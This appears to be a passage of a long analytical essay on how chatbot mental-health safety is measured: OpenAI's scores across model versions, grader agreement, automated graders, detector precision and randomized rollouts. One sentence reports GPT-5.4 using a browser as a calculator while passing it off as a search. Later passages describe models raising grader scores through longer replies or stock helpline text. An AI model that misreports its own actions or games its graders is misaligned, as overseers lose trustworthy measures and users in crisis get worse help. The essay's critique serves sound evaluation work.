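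To reweight the results, the company has to know how common each type of conversation is, which requires a reliable way of detecting each type. Reweighting can't correct for a type that the test leaves out, because there are no results to weight. The weighted failure rate also becomes unstable when a few cases carry most of the weight. If the test set in the example had 200 conversations, only 20 would be single messages with clear signs, and one extra failure among them would raise the weighted failure rate by 4 percentage points.

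### When a test finds no failures

When a model passes every case, the rule of three gives an upper limit on how often it might still fail. If it has no failures in *n* independent trials, its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. This is because a model with failure rate *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of giving *n* clean replies in a row, and that chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So 100 clean replies are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%, and 1,000 with a rate of up to about 0.3%.

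The rule also shows how many fewer messages a company has to check if it selects those where bad replies are more likely. It would have to check 1.5 million random messages to have a 95% chance of seeing a bad reply that occurs once in every 500,000. If it first picked out the messages with signs of psychosis or mania, and the model failed on 2% of them, it would need to check about 150 of those for the same chance.

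The limit applies only to conversations like those in the test, and only if the model gives its usual reply each time. But a chatbot's replies vary between attempts. A conversation that goes wrong one time in 50 will pass a single check 98% of the time. Generating 100 replies to it would have an 87% chance of exposing the problem. This takes little effort compared with finding new conversations, and it separates the cases where the model always fails from those where it fails occasionally.

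Forecasts of rare failures can be badly wrong even with a large and representative sample. Williams and colleagues fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates. OpenAI reports that the typical forecast across all the models they studied was off by a factor of 1.5. But GPT-5.4 used a web browser as a calculator and passed this off as a search in 35.2 of every 100,000 messages, compared with a forecast of 1.7. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. For failures too rare for the method to detect, OpenAI still relies on red-teaming, which can find them but not measure how often they occur.

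### Training on the test's rules

OpenAI trains ChatGPT on the same taxonomies that it uses to grade the replies. If some test conversations were also used in training, the model would in effect have seen the answers. A careful company can prevent this by keeping the two sets apart, but even a test with entirely new conversations can't reveal what the taxonomies leave out. For example, if a taxonomy has no entry for a manic user who wants help with a reckless investment, the trainers won't reward the model for urging caution and the graders won't mark it down for enthusiasm. ChatGPT could then get a perfect score and still help such a user apply for a loan to make the investment.

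A model can also learn to score higher without becoming more helpful. OpenAI found a related problem with HealthBench, its open test of 5,000 health conversations, in which graders check each reply against a list of criteria written for that conversation. Longer replies tend to meet more criteria, so OpenAI began to adjust the scores for length. Before the adjustment, GPT-5.1 scored 64.2 and GPT-5.2 scored 60.7. After it, GPT-5.1 scored 50.9 and GPT-5.2 scored 56.8, because GPT-5.1's replies were about 60% longer on average. In a mental-health test, a model might similarly add a helpline number to every reply because doing so raises its score, even when the person has just said that they called the helpline and it didn't help.

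OpenAI took half the prompts in each of GPT-6 Astra's fixed jailbreak tests from an attacking program it had not used to produce training data, so it could check whether the model had learned more than how to resist one attacker. This was a sensible precaution, but the October document describes nothing similar for mental health. In a comparable check, clinicians who had never seen the taxonomies would write the cases and decide what counts as a good reply.

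OpenAI measured live traffic against the same rules, so the 65% fall there can't serve as an independent check on them either.

### The same model with different scores

After October, OpenAI kept publishing mental-health scores with its new models. Each document also includes scores for some older models, so readers can check whether a model gets the same result twice. The October document and the GPT-5.1 document both include scores for the August and October versions of GPT-5.

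| Test set | August model, first document | August model, second document | October model, first document | October model, second document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.251 | 0.926 | 0.944 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.688 | 0.976 | 0.986 |
| Self-harm, intent | 0.874 | 0.893 | 0.933 | 0.893 |
| Self-harm, instructions | 0.805 | 0.858 | 0.890 | 0.943 |

The second document also shows a large improvement on mental health, but none on conversations about self-harm intent, where both models score 0.893. In the first document, failures on those conversations fell by almost half. OpenAI doesn't comment on the difference.

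A small test set may be part of the explanation. The second document's self-harm intent scores for all three default models could come from a set of as few as 121 conversations, with 108, 108 and 110 acceptable replies. If the set is about that size, each score has a margin of error of 5 or 6 percentage points, about as large as the original improvement.

Chance is less likely to explain the change in the emotional reliance score, which rose from 0.507 to 0.688 for the August model. If the set still had more than 1,000 conversations, as it did in October according to OpenAI, a change that large must mean the company altered the conversations or the grading. OpenAI had warned that the new tests "may evolve over time". That is reasonable for an internal tool, but readers can therefore compare only scores from the same document.

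In the second document, GPT-5.1 Instant did worse than the October model on both new tests. The failure rate rose from 5.6% to 11.7% on mental health and from 1.4% to 5.5% on emotional reliance. This comparison is probably fairer than the one between August and October, because OpenAI created the test sets before it released GPT-5.1. OpenAI called the regressions "slight", which is fair in absolute terms. But its headline two weeks earlier had used relative terms, and by that measure failures doubled on mental health and almost quadrupled on emotional reliance.

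The second document also gives the first scores for the Thinking models, which users could choose instead of the default. GPT-5 Thinking scored 0.466 on mental health, failing more than half of the cases, while the default model at the time failed about 6%. GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 0.684. By then OpenAI was rerouting some sensitive conversations to safer models, which would have protected some of these users. But the October headline described "ChatGPT", and the tests behind it covered only the default model.

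### Tests with simulated users

By early 2026, some of the fixed transcripts had become too easy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), published in March, introduced tests in which a simulated user holds a long conversation with the model and reacts to what it writes. The simulated users are realistic but try to draw out bad replies. Unlike with a fixed transcript, the model has to deal with the consequences of its own replies, so the test can show whether it lets a conversation go wrong. But no two models have quite the same conversation, so a difference in scores may partly reflect what the simulated user happened to do.

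OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published in May, has scores for four successive default models.

| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.818 | 0.976 | 0.842 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.976 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.999 | 0.963 | 0.913 |

The mental-health test was already too easy when OpenAI introduced it. GPT-5.2 Instant, an older model by then, got a perfect score in both the March and May documents, so no later model could score higher. GPT-5.2 could still fail with some psychotic or manic users. If the test amounted to 50 independent conversations, the rule of three would allow for a failure rate of up to 6% in similar conversations.

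The failure rate on self-harm more than tripled over two releases, from 2.4% for GPT-5.2 to 7.6% for GPT-5.3 and 8.7% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI acknowledged the first increase in March. In May it compared GPT-5.5 only with GPT-5.3 and found the two "largely comparable". A company that always uses the previous release as its baseline may not notice its models getting steadily worse, because each can be about as good as the one before. OpenAI did print the scores of all four models. It also says that it saw no increase in undesired responses when it tested GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 with real users, and that it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

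These scores also changed between documents. GPT-5.2's self-harm score rose from 0.920 in March to 0.976 in May. That change is larger than the difference between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5, so that difference means little on its own.

For emotional reliance, the failure rate rose from 0.5% with GPT-5.3 to 3.7% with GPT-5.5. OpenAI notes that the change was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could plausibly have produced it. But with a few hundred independent messages per model, a sevenfold increase would normally be significant. The test must therefore contain less information than that, perhaps because it has few conversations and the bad replies cluster in a handful of them. Such a test can miss a serious deterioration, so the lack of significance is weak evidence about whether the model got worse.

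### From messages to conversations

In the simulated-user tests, the score is the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's policy. But a person in a crisis has a whole conversation with the model, and one dangerous reply may be enough to do harm. GPT-5.5 Instant's self-harm score of 0.913 means 8.7% of its messages violated the policy. If each message failed independently of the others, the chance that ten replies would all comply would be 0.913¹⁰, or about 40%. For GPT-5.2, which scored 0.976, it would be 78%.

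The failures are probably not independent, because some simulated users are harder to deal with than others, and a bad reply stays in the conversation and makes another more likely. At an average of 0.87 bad replies per ten-reply conversation, the share of conversations with no bad replies depends heavily on how the failures are spread across conversations.

| How the failures are distributed | Clean ten-reply conversations |
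|---|---|
| At most one per conversation | 13% |
| Independent | 40% |
| Four in each conversation that goes wrong | 78% |
| All ten replies in each conversation that goes wrong | 91% |

The third or fourth row is probably closer to the truth than the first two. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the share of conversations with at least one bad reply, which it can calculate from the grades it already has. That share would also be easier to understand, since readers would know how many simulated users got at least one bad reply.

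OpenAI changed the tests again with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The main score, now called the safe completion rate, covers the model's actions as well as its replies. In new test conversations about self-harm and violence, no single message reveals the danger, so the model has to infer it from the whole conversation. OpenAI reports significant gains on all of these, and gains over GPT-5.6 Sol in all six of its tests for users under 18, which include self-harm, emotional reliance and eating disorders. It also reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests. But it warns that scores from earlier system cards are generally not comparable with the new ones. OpenAI has therefore published mental-health scores for about a year without a continuous series that would show how much its models improved from GPT-5 to GPT-6.

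### Open test sets

Outsiders can examine a test set much more closely when the company publishes it, as OpenAI did with HealthBench. HealthBench's overall score doesn't show how well models handle mental health in particular, so Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) selected the relevant conversations for *HealthBench-Psych*. They used a language model to screen HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, then had clinicians check the selection in two rounds. They also mixed in clearly irrelevant conversations as controls, without telling the clinicians which ones they were. They released the resulting 610 conversations with the models' replies, the grades and the code, so anyone who disagrees with the selection can change it and recalculate the scores. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this with the Production Benchmarks.

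OpenAI's MentalHealthBench is open too. OpenAI created it because most earlier tests focused on emergencies and judged replies by broad, predefined criteria. People also ask chatbots about everyday stress, difficult relationships and how to support someone they care about. According to DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), a brief that the Chinese outlet labels as machine-generated, the set has 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages and 5,262 weighted criteria for grading the replies. The conversations range from everyday problems to emergencies, and the simulated users include teenagers, adults and caregivers. Clinicians from 22 countries helped build the set.

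Synthetic conversations don't necessarily favor a new model the way a collection of an old model's failures does, unless OpenAI kept only the ones its existing models did poorly on. They also raise fewer privacy problems, which is probably why OpenAI could publish them. But any company can now train its models on the published set, so high scores will gradually mean less. OpenAI could reduce this problem by keeping a second, unpublished set of the same kind and reporting both scores.

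The weighted criteria may hide serious failures. Each conversation has about four criteria, and if the final score is an average over all criteria in all conversations, a model could make up for a dangerous reply in an emergency with warm and practical advice about exam stress. A separate count of dangerous replies would keep these failures visible.

The set is also too small to find rare failures in most languages. If OpenAI divided the conversations evenly, each language would have about 64. A model that gave no dangerous replies in those 64 might still give them in almost 5% of such conversations.

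## Who grades the responses, and how far graders agree

OpenAI used both clinicians and language models to decide which replies failed for its October claim. It published a little about how often the clinicians agreed with one another, but nothing about how often the models agreed with the clinicians.

### OpenAI's clinicians

The clinicians came from OpenAI's own network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists. More than 170 of them helped with the update in one or more ways, such as writing ideal replies, rating replies for safety or giving general advice. The reported falls of 39% to 52% compared with GPT-4o are based on more than 1,800 replies, which psychiatrists and psychologists graded.

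OpenAI calls these graders "independent" but doesn't say whether any of them also wrote the ideal replies. A clinician who did both might well prefer a model trained on replies like their own.

OpenAI left out the failure rates, the confidence intervals, the rubric, the number of clinicians who graded each reply, and how it handled disagreements between them. It also doesn't mention blinding, which would mean hiding which model wrote each reply from the clinicians. A grader who knows that a reply comes from the new, supposedly safer model may grade it more leniently.

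OpenAI did report that the clinicians agreed on 71-77% of grades, which it described as "fair" reliability.

### What 74% agreement is worth

Two graders who marked replies at random would still agree on many of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

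Suppose two clinicians agree on 74% of replies, and each marks 30% as undesired. By chance, both would mark a reply as undesired 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3) and as acceptable 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), so they would agree on 58%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is then (0.74 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.38. The same 74% agreement can give a higher or lower kappa, depending on what share of replies the clinicians mark as undesired.

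| Share marked undesired | Agreement by chance | Kappa at 74% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.48 |
| 30% | 58% | 0.38 |
| 20% | 68% | 0.19 |
| 15% | 74.5% | −0.02 |

On a scale that many researchers use, "fair" means a kappa between 0.21 and 0.40. If OpenAI used the word that way, 74% agreement would imply that the clinicians marked roughly 21% to 32% of the replies as undesired. This estimate is the closest outsiders can get to an absolute rate from the clinicians' review, but it depends on a guess about what OpenAI meant by "fair."

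Kappa can also mislead when nearly all the grades are the same. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), an automated grader checked 105 responses for inaccurate descriptions and agreed with the human graders on 102. Kappa was 0 because the automated grader passed every response, including the three that the humans failed. The 97% agreement doesn't show that it missed every failure, while kappa alone would suggest that the automated and human graders hardly ever agreed. It's best to publish both figures, along with a count of each kind of disagreement.

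Random mistakes by graders usually make an improvement look smaller. If each clinician misgraded 15% of acceptable replies and 15% of undesired ones at random, two clinicians would agree about 74% of the time. If undesired responses truly fell by 65%, from 30% to 10.5%, the clinicians would record a fall of 38%, from 36% to about 22%. Random mistakes alone could therefore produce a gap as large as the one between OpenAI's 65% reduction in live traffic and the 39% reduction its clinicians found. This assumes that every reply has a correct grade, which some clinicians would dispute.

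### Why clinicians disagree

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists graded 360 chatbot replies on eight factors, using the same rubric and instructions. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between replies. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the factors, below the 0.40 that researchers usually treat as the minimum. The psychiatrists agreed most on replies about ADHD and least on replies about suicide and self-harm.

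The psychiatrists differed consistently, with average ratings up to 1.69 points apart on a five-point scale. In interviews, they defended their grades with different ideas of good care, which the paper labels safety-first, engagement-centered and culturally informed. For example, if a user hints at wanting to die, one clinician may want the chatbot to give a crisis line at once, while another may want it to ask a question first so that the person keeps talking. They would then disagree about whether an update that makes the chatbot mention the crisis line sooner is an improvement or a step back. Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common such divisions are, but they show that training and a shared rubric don't always remove them.

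Graders tend to agree more when the questions are narrower. VERA-MH is an open test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, developed at the mental-health company Spring Health. Agreement among the 15 clinicians in an early trial was relatively low, according to the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025). The developers then cut down the questions and arranged them as a flowchart, and *VERA-MH* (2026) credits these changes with helping automated graders and clinicians to agree much of the time. For *K-Bench*, Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians answer 47 detailed questions about conversations involving suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse. Pairs of clinicians gave the same answer 89.4% of the time on the main questions, but 65.7% of the time when rating the severity of a suicide risk.

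A rubric can also produce agreement by leaving out questions that clinicians disagree on. High agreement shows that the graders understood the rules the same way, but the rules may still be wrong.

When clinicians disagree, companies usually average the ratings or take a majority vote. This works for careless mistakes, which partly cancel out, but when clinicians differ in philosophy, the result depends on who sits on the panel. Jafari and colleagues argue for preserving the disagreement and learning from it. A company still needs a figure to publish, but it could calculate the reduction separately for each clinician who graded enough replies. If the strict and lenient graders all find a fall of about 40%, the claim doesn't depend on whose philosophy is right. If one finds a fall of 60% and another finds none, the company should tell readers.

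### How an automated grader works

Clinicians can't grade thousands of replies every time a model changes, so most published scores come from automated graders. OpenAI's HealthBench uses a typical design. The grader receives the conversation, the chatbot's last reply and one criterion, for example that the reply asks whether the user is safe. It returns a short explanation and marks the criterion true or false. A program repeats this for every criterion, adds up the points for those the reply meets, including negative points for bad behavior, and divides by the maximum possible score. The results depend a good deal on the grader's instructions. HealthBench's instructions require a reply to meet every part of a criterion, but not to include every example that follows "such as".

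OpenAI's addendum says only that language models graded the October tests. It doesn't name them or describe any check of their grades.

Researchers check a grader by having clinicians grade some of the same conversations. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, did this for VERA-MH with 90 simulated conversations, 30 each from GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Each conversation went to three of six clinicians, who graded it without knowing which chatbot had written the replies. They judged whether the chatbot noticed a possible risk, asked about it, guided the user to human care, was supportive, and respected the limits of an AI. The grades ranged from best practice to high potential for harm.

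The clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that works for more than two graders. Four language models then graded the same conversations with the same rubric, and their agreement with the clinicians' majority verdict ranged from 0.77 to 0.82. Each model's agreement with itself over five runs was 0.92 or higher.

These are good results, but the graders missed 15% to 23% of the cases that the clinicians' consensus put in the most harmful category. When two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". All six clinicians had trained together on the rubric and, like the researchers, worked for Spring Health, so clinicians elsewhere might agree less.

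In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) describe SIM-VAIL, an automated test in which simulated users with psychiatric vulnerabilities try to draw out bad replies. They collected 488 ratings of single exchanges from a larger group of 27 clinicians. The correlation between the automated grader's scores and a clinician's was 0.49, compared with 0.41 between two clinicians. A similar check for *DistressBench* (2026), a test of crisis support, used three clinicians and a panel of three automated graders.

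| Study | Material clinicians graded | Clinicians with one another | Grader with clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bentley and colleagues | 90 conversations | alpha 0.77 | alpha 0.77–0.82 (consensus) |
| Vowels and colleagues | 151 conversations | 89.4% agreement | 94.2% agreement (consensus) |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 488 ratings of exchanges | correlation 0.41 | correlation 0.49 (individuals) |
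| *DistressBench* | 75 tasks | kappa 0.64 | kappa 0.73 (individuals) |

The measures differ, so the rows can't be compared with one another. Within each row, the automated grader matches the clinicians at least as well as they match one another. This doesn't show that it grades better than a clinician, because any grader will match a consensus of three people, which contains fewer random errors, more often than one person's grades. If the clinicians in K-Bench made independent errors on yes-or-no questions, an additional clinician of the same skill would match the consensus about 94% of the time, as the automated grader does. When Bentley and colleagues treated GPT-4o as one more grader alongside the clinicians, overall agreement was 0.76, almost the same as without it. A good automated grader is therefore about as reliable as one more clinician using the same rubric.

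Easy decisions can also inflate agreement. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots on more than 32,000 simulated conversations with teenagers and checked its grader against clinicians on 30 of them. The grader matched the clinicians' majority on 91% of 612 decisions, but most of these were about whether a criterion applied. Only 58 were about how well the chatbot had done on a criterion that did apply, and on those the alpha was 0.66.

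### How a grader can create a false improvement

A grader that is always a little too strict or too lenient distorts the scores of the models being compared, but may not change their order. Flathers and colleagues had GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash grade the same replies from 20 models to the 610 conversations in HealthBench-Psych. The three graders ranked the models almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.95. But the scores Gemini gave were on average 0.12 higher than Haiku's, on a scale with a maximum of 1. That difference is larger than the gap between the first and fifteenth models.

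A change of grader can therefore look like a change in the chatbot. GPT-5.5's replies scored 0.585 when Haiku graded them and 0.689 when Gemini did. A company that switched from Haiku to Gemini between two releases could report an 18% improvement even if the replies were identical. Updating the grader's underlying model or instructions could have the same effect and be harder to notice. OpenAI's scores for the same model changed between its October and November documents, and a revised grader is one possible reason.

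Graders may also favor models from their own family. In HealthBench-Psych, Gemini scored Google's models 0.12 higher than the other graders did, but it was about as generous to other companies' models. After the researchers corrected for how strictly each grader scored overall, no grader favored its own family by more than 0.01. Weilnhammer and colleagues checked for family bias differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had come out safest in their original test, which used Anthropic's models as both simulated user and grader. When GPT-5 took both roles, Claude's average score for concerning behavior rose from 1.0 to 1.9 out of 10, still below the 3.0 that the next-best chatbot had received in the original test. They conclude that family bias didn't produce the ranking, but they didn't retest the other chatbots with GPT-5, so the comparison is incomplete.

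If a grader favors all of a company's models equally, that bias mostly cancels out when the company compares two of them. A bias toward the newer model would not cancel out, and could develop if the company trained the grader and the new model on the same examples of good replies.

Stock phrases are probably a greater danger, because a grader can easily spot a hotline number but has more trouble judging the quality of the rest of the reply. In *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026), three automated graders similarly agreed fairly well on risks identifiable from specific wording, such as a stated dose (alpha 0.53 to 0.71), but poorly on risks that call for clinical judgment, such as overconfident claims (0.31).

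Suppose 20% of a model's replies are undesired both before and after an update, and the only change is that the new model adds a hotline number to every reply. The grader flags 80% of the old model's undesired replies but only 40% of the new model's, because the hotline number makes them seem safer. It also wrongly flags 10% of the good replies from both models. The measured rate of undesired replies falls by a third, from 24% to 16%, although the true rate is still 20%.

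OpenAI found with HealthBench that longer replies can have the same effect. Even the people in VERA-MH's practice rounds agreed less about chatbots that gave long, many-sided replies.

Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, tested whether a grader was simply rewarding the headings that a prompt had added to answers. The prompt told models to list the evidence under fixed headings and not to give a firm medical answer without enough of it. Afrasyab then kept the headings but told the models to commit to an answer anyway. The rate of unsafe answers rose from 23% to 80%, so the grader was not passing answers for their headings alone. A company could run a similar test for mental health by adding hotline text to replies that clinicians had failed and counting how many the grader then passed.

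The same study used two graders to measure the effect of the special prompt. The share of answers graded unsafe fell by 24.7 percentage points with GPT-5.4-nano as the grader and by 13.1 points with Claude Sonnet 5 grading the same answers. The prompt helped according to both graders, but the measured benefit was almost twice as large with GPT-5.4-nano.

Automated graders also tend to be too generous. In *CounselBench*, a test developed with 100 mental-health professionals, automated graders overrated replies and overlooked safety concerns that the experts had raised. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) compared four automated graders with experts and also found inflated scores. The graders were reliable when judging how informative a reply was, but less reliable on empathy and safety.

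### Remedies and their costs

The most useful remedy is to have clinicians grade a subset of replies from both the old and the new model. OpenAI's clinicians have already graded more than 1,800 such replies. Running the automated grader on them would cost almost nothing and would show how often it agrees with the clinicians, and whether it overrates the newer model's replies more than the older one's.

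A new subset requires many clinician grades. To estimate within about 8 percentage points what share of undesired responses a grader catches, researchers need around 100 undesired responses. If 10% of replies are undesired, clinicians have to grade 1,000 replies to find that many, which takes 3,000 grades if three clinicians grade each reply. The company then has to repeat much of this work for each new model, because a grader may be less accurate on responses in an unfamiliar style. In the VERA-MH study, when GPT-4o was the grader, its agreement with the clinicians was 0.92 on conversations with GPT-4o and 0.71 on those with Gemini 3.

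With such a subset, the company can correct the automated failure rate. If the grader catches a share *s* of undesired responses and wrongly fails a share *f* of acceptable ones, then:

corrected rate = (measured rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

For example, if a grader with *s* = 80% and *f* = 10% measures a fall from 38% to 17%, the measured reduction is 55%. The corrected rates are 40% and 10%, so the true reduction is 75%. The correction adds uncertainty because *s* and *f* are estimates, and it is especially unreliable when undesired responses are rare, as in live traffic.

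The formula also fails if the clinicians graded an unusual sample. Clinicians in Afrasyab's study found that GPT-5.4-nano caught every unsafe answer but also failed 45% of the safe ones. GPT-5.4-nano measured a 24.7% failure rate with the special prompt, which the formula corrects to −37%, an impossible result. The grader must have failed a smaller share of the safe answers in the full set than in the sample the clinicians reviewed.

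Using several grader models from different companies multiplies the computing cost but still costs far less than clinicians' time. It protects against one model's quirks but not against faults the models share. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), pooling four graders didn't improve agreement with clinicians on a sample of 50 replies. When two approvals were enough for a pass, the panel passed 16 replies that the stricter clinician had failed. When all four graders had to approve, that number fell to 8 or 9, but this rule can also fail more good replies. The best single grader did about as well as the panel.

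A company can guard against drift by freezing the grader, as Vowels and colleagues did with a fixed version of GPT-4o. But a frozen grader becomes outdated, and newer chatbots may make mistakes it can't recognize. A company that prefers to update its grader can keep the old chatbot's replies and regrade them alongside the new chatbot's, so that both failure rates come from the same grader. This takes only some computing time.

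## Measuring rates in live conversations

The 65-80% in OpenAI's October headline comes from an online measurement, meaning one made on live traffic. To make one, a company first runs a detector, usually a language model or a smaller classifier, over its traffic to find conversations in which someone may be suicidal, psychotic or overly attached to the chatbot. It then grades the replies in those conversations. If the detector picks the wrong conversations, the result is unreliable even when the grading is perfect.

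### Finding one message in ten thousand

A detector's sensitivity, or recall, is the share of true cases it flags. Its specificity is the share of all other messages it does not flag. Its precision is the share of flagged messages that are true cases, which depends on both the detector and how common true cases are.

OpenAI estimated that about 1 message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a detector with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity screens a million messages. It flags 90 of the 100 true cases, but also 0.1% of the other 999,900 messages, or about 1,000. Only about 8% of the flagged messages are therefore true cases. OpenAI acknowledges this problem in a footnote, comparing it to testing for a rare disease. The company must accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the unsafe conversations.

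False alarms make an improvement look smaller than it is. In the table, the old model fails on 20% of the true cases and the new model on 7%, and the grader wrongly marks 1% of the falsely flagged messages as failures throughout.

| Per million messages | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Failures among 90 true cases | 18 | 6.3 |
| "Failures" among 1,000 false alarms | 10 | 10 |
| Measured failure rate | 2.6% | 1.5% |

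The true failure rate falls by 65%, but the measured rate falls by only about 42%. Even if the new model never failed on a true case, the measured rate would fall by only 64%. OpenAI's 65% for mental health must therefore have come from data with fewer false alarms than in this example, or from a higher starting failure rate. Perhaps the company ran a second check on flagged conversations, or included milder and more common cases. The October post doesn't report the detector's sensitivity, specificity or precision. If many false alarms remained, the real improvement was larger than the company claimed.

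Missed cases can have the opposite effect. A detector is most likely to miss people who only hint at their distress, and a chatbot may well miss the same hints. Suppose the detector misses 10% of cases, and the chatbot fails on half of those both before and after the update. The failure rate among all true cases falls from 23% to 11.3%, a reduction of 51%, while the company measures a 65% reduction among the cases it detects.

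### When the detector changes

Now suppose engineers adjust the detector between the two periods, and its specificity falls from 99.9% to 99.7% while its sensitivity stays at 90%. It now raises about 3,000 false alarms per million messages. The chatbot still fails on 20% of the true cases, but the measured failure rate drops from 2.6% to 1.6%, an apparent 40% reduction, because harmless messages make up more of the flagged set. If the company counted failures per million messages instead, the count would rise from 28 to 48.

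To rule this out, the company can store conversations from both periods and run one version of the detector over all of them. OpenAI doesn't say whether it did so in October.

Even a frozen detector can behave differently with a new model if the detector reads the chatbot's replies as well as the user's messages. If the new model mentions helplines more readily, for example, the detector may flag more of the mild conversations, which are easier to handle. A detector that reads only the user's messages avoids part of this problem, but people write differently depending on how the chatbot answers them.

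### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Epidemiologists have long had to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The share of people who test positive, *F*, combines true positives and false ones. If *P* is the true prevalence, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity, then:

*F* = *Se* × *P* + (1 − *Sp*)(1 − *P*)

Solving for *P* gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, published in 1978:

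*P* = (*F* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

This is the formula for correcting an automated grader's failure rate, written with different symbols. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting the corrected rate with a confidence interval.

In the example, the detector flags 0.109% of messages, and the formula correctly gives a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, but only because the specificity is known to be exactly 99.9%. If the company believed it was 99.95%, the formula would give 6.6 in 10,000, and if it believed 99.89%, the estimate would be negative. To estimate the false-alarm rate to within 0.01 percentage points, clinicians would have to check about 380,000 messages that are not true cases.

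Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, write that the Rogan-Gladen method's two main faults are that it often gives negative prevalences and that it treats the test's accuracy as certain. But Rogan and Gladen also provided a variance formula that allows for uncertainty about the test's accuracy, and this uncertainty can be very large. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, work through a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) had a positive rapid HIV test. The corrected figure is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so a simple 95% interval runs from below zero to almost 10%. About four fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty about the specificity, which the researchers estimated from only 32 people without HIV.

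Edwards and colleagues advise using separate error rates for each group in a comparison unless there is reason to think the rates are equal. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that reusing one set of error rates across several chatbots assumes the grader makes the same mistakes with all of them. A company that corrects its before-and-after rates for grader error would therefore need human labels from both periods.

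Having people check the flagged messages is usually more practical. Reviewing 1,090 of them is feasible, and once reviewers remove the false alarms, the failure rate among the rest needs no correction for precision. To estimate how many cases the detector misses, reviewers also have to check some messages it didn't flag.

### What else changed between August and October

OpenAI doesn't say whether it compared real users' conversations with the August and October versions of GPT-5 over the same weeks or over different periods. If the periods differed, anything else that changed between them would affect the result. Alongside the update, OpenAI expanded access to crisis hotlines, rerouted sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks. OpenAI noted the following February that it had also introduced parental controls in September.

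A company can fairly count such measures if its claim is about the whole product. But if a crisis banner leads people to leave the chat early, there will be fewer of the long conversations in which models tend to fail, and the measured failure rate will fall whether those people called a helpline or gave up.

A drop in the failure rate is harder to defend as an improvement when it comes from a change in who uses the chatbot. Suppose that 1,000 people a week have difficult conversations about suicide and the model fails in 20% of them. After a widely reported lawsuit, another 1,000 people a week send blunt test messages, and the model fails on 2% of those. The overall failure rate falls by 45%, from 20% to 11%, even though the model is the same and still fails 200 people a week who need help.

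These shifts can be as large as the effect of a new model. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior in ChatGPT and found that their rates often varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models. OpenAI changed the system prompt during those deployments, which may explain some of the variation. Anyone comparing only the rates before and after a model's release would have mistaken some of this variation for an effect of the new model.

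### Randomized rollout

A company can remove most of this confounding by randomly assigning users to the old or new version during the same weeks. News coverage, school holidays and new banners then affect both groups equally. Software companies routinely do this in A/B tests. But *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that research on such rollouts has focused mostly on engagement and system performance, with little attention to releasing new models while the data are shifting.

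The company should assign each user, rather than each message, to one version of the model, because a bad reply can affect the rest of a conversation. It should then count bad replies per 100,000 users assigned to each version, whether or not the detector flagged those users. Suppose the new model more often asks people whether they are thinking about suicide, and more of them say yes. The detector will flag more people in that group, including some with milder problems, so the flagged conversations in the two groups will no longer be comparable. Even when counting across all assigned users, the company would still need to check that the detector works equally well in both groups.

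The main difficulty is the number of messages needed. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 messages is relevant and the old model fails on 7% of those. An 80% chance of detecting a fall to 3.5%, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 6.3 million messages per group, of which about 630 would be relevant. Detecting a fall to 6% requires 95 million per group. These figures assume that the detector finds every case and that each message is independent, so a real test would have to be larger.

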